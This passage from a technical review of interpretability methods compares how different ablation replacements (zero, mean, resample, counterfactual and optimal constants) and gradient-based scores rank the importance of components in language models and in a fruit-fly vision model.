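Mishra found a similar problem when ranking attention heads. The model's reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the loss on the final answer was only 0.00065 and hardly distinguished the heads. Using this loss to choose 40 of the 336 heads to remove left accuracy 27.6 points lower than using the loss over the reasoning.

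Ahmad and colleagues also compared statements that differed in only one fact, and such narrow comparisons make the importance of a single component less ambiguous. Given a pair of prompts, researchers can measure that importance by putting the component's activation from the second prompt into the run on the first and seeing what is lost, or by doing the reverse and seeing what is restored. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two methods' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium for sentences in which unrelated names replaced the original ones.

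Redundancy can hide a neuron's importance even on a narrow task. Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". As in their sufficiency test, they zeroed almost all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers. The table gives the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
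|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

When the neuron in layer 14 is the only one left in its group, it produces most of the group's effect, but removing it alone makes almost no difference because the others compensate. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So the importance of single neurons is measurable in some groups, but a small effect from removing a neuron doesn't show that it contributes little.

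*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case in two Llama 3.2 models. Masking one, two or three of the four critical neurons did mild damage, while masking all four raised perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude. The results were almost the same at different numerical precisions, so rounding can't explain them.

### Removing every connection in a fly-vision model

In a small enough network, one can remove every component, one at a time, and compare the results with a ranking. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) did this with flyvis, a model of the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. The model's wiring follows a map of the real brain, and training determined the remaining parameters. Each of its 604 connections represents all the contacts from one cell type to another.

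Dhawan removed each connection separately in ten trained copies of the model and measured two responses to moving stripes. Three repetitions always gave the same 20 most important connections, and the full rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98. Single connections therefore had measurable effects in this model, where each connection is a much larger part of the whole than a neuron is in a language model.

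Dhawan replaced the current that a connection carries with zero or with its average over films of stripes moving in other directions, among other values. A gradient estimate that takes the replacement into account is

$$s_j = w_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \Big\langle \frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\, r_j \Big\rangle ,$$

where $M$ is the measured response, $w_j$ the strength of the connection, $x$ the input to the cells and $r_j$ the replacement current. The first term estimates what the response loses when the strength goes to zero, and the second subtracts what the replacement restores.

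Suppose connection A carries a current of 10 and averages 9, while B carries 3 and averages −1, and each unit of current adds 1 to the response. Setting the current to zero lowers the response by 10 for A and 3 for B, but replacing it with its average lowers the response by 1 for A and 4 for B. A score that measures current relative to zero is therefore correct for the first kind of removal but ranks A and B in the wrong order for the second.

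The table compares gradient estimates and integrated gradients with the measured effects. The second-to-last column gives the chance that a random connection from the true top 20 ranks above a random one from the rest.

| Score | Baseline of the score | Replacement | Rank correlation | Chance of outranking | True top 20 found in the score's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | zero | zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
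| Gradient | zero | average | 0.13 | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| Gradient | average | average | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.70 | 0.94 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | average | 0.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | average | average | 0.48 | 0.95 | 10.1 |

Matching the baseline to the replacement raised the gradient's rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.87. It made less difference to how well the gradient identified the most important connections, which was fairly good with either baseline. The rank correlation also depends on the order of the hundreds of weaker connections. Integrated gradients had a lower rank correlation than the simple gradient, probably because they scale everything together, as conductance does in Inception, while the test removed one connection at a time.

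Even knowing the exact effect of each single connection didn't identify a small set that could reproduce the model's response. Dhawan ranked connections by their measured effects, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero. Reproducing that response on six of eight films typically took 320 of the 604 connections.

### Inhibitory connections and leaking information

Dhawan had predicted that the rankings would mostly miss inhibitory connections, through which one cell suppresses another. A miss was a connection in the true top 20 but outside the score's top 40. Ten models with two responses each gave 400 possible misses.

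| Replacement and score | Missed | Inhibitory share of those missed | Inhibitory share of the true top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the same film, integrated gradients from zero | 166 | 56% | 48% |
| Average on the same film, gradient from zero | 149 | 63% | 48% |
| Average on other films, matched integrated gradients | 127 | 44% | 43–46% |
| Average on other films, matched gradient | 72 | 50% | 43–46% |

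The first two rows seem to support the prediction, but in the last two the rankings missed inhibitory connections about as often as expected from their share of the top 20. Dhawan changed the replacement and the scores' baseline between the two tests, so it is unclear which change removed the excess.

The first replacement was also flawed because a connection's average current on a film carries information about that film, such as the direction of motion, so the "removed" connections still helped the model. In 16 of 20 cases, a search using this replacement found a set of connections, typically four or five, that seemed to reproduce the response. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the information must have come from the replacement currents.

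### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson avoid such leaks by requiring the replacement to be independent of the input. Their optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x; a),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the intact model's output, $f(x; a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average.

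No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the constant $a^*$. Replacing the component with random values does the average of the damage done by each value, and no single value does less damage than $a^*$. If zero, mean or resample ablation does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage comes from the replacement value, because all of these methods remove the same information.

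The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose neuron A is equally often at 8 and 10, neuron B is equally often at 0 and 4, and each activation adds directly to the output. The average squared errors are:

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 82 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes A seem ten times as important as B, although A varies less and so carries less information about the input. In this linear example, the mean is also the optimal constant, but in a real network, spoofing can make another constant less harmful than the mean.

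In GPT-2 Small, Li and Janson compared other ablation methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a sentence that differs only in the names. They consider this the best earlier way to isolate the information a component carries. Its ranking of attention heads and feed-forward layers had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 with that from zero ablation.

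The replacement value also affects how small a sufficient circuit seems to be. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections between components, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62 per cent lower loss than the best under mean ablation, and 88 per cent lower loss than the best under resample ablation.

One limit of optimal ablation is that, like mean ablation, it gives a score of zero to a neuron with a constant activation. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated, so researchers have to refit them for each set of ablated components. Li and Janson found this impractical for search methods that test many sets in turn.

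The replacement matters less when researchers compare large sets of neurons. Li and Subramani found that the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation of their neuron circuits had correlations of at least 0.80. Mean ablation made the circuits look more specific to their tasks. For circuits chosen by integrated gradients, the gap was 36.1 points under mean ablation and 29.4 under zero ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement in a model with 32 billion parameters. Removing the neurons associated with one of four kinds of task always hurt that kind more than removing other neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, an average or the value from an alternative input. Values from the alternative input did the most damage, as expected, because they push the model towards a wrong answer.
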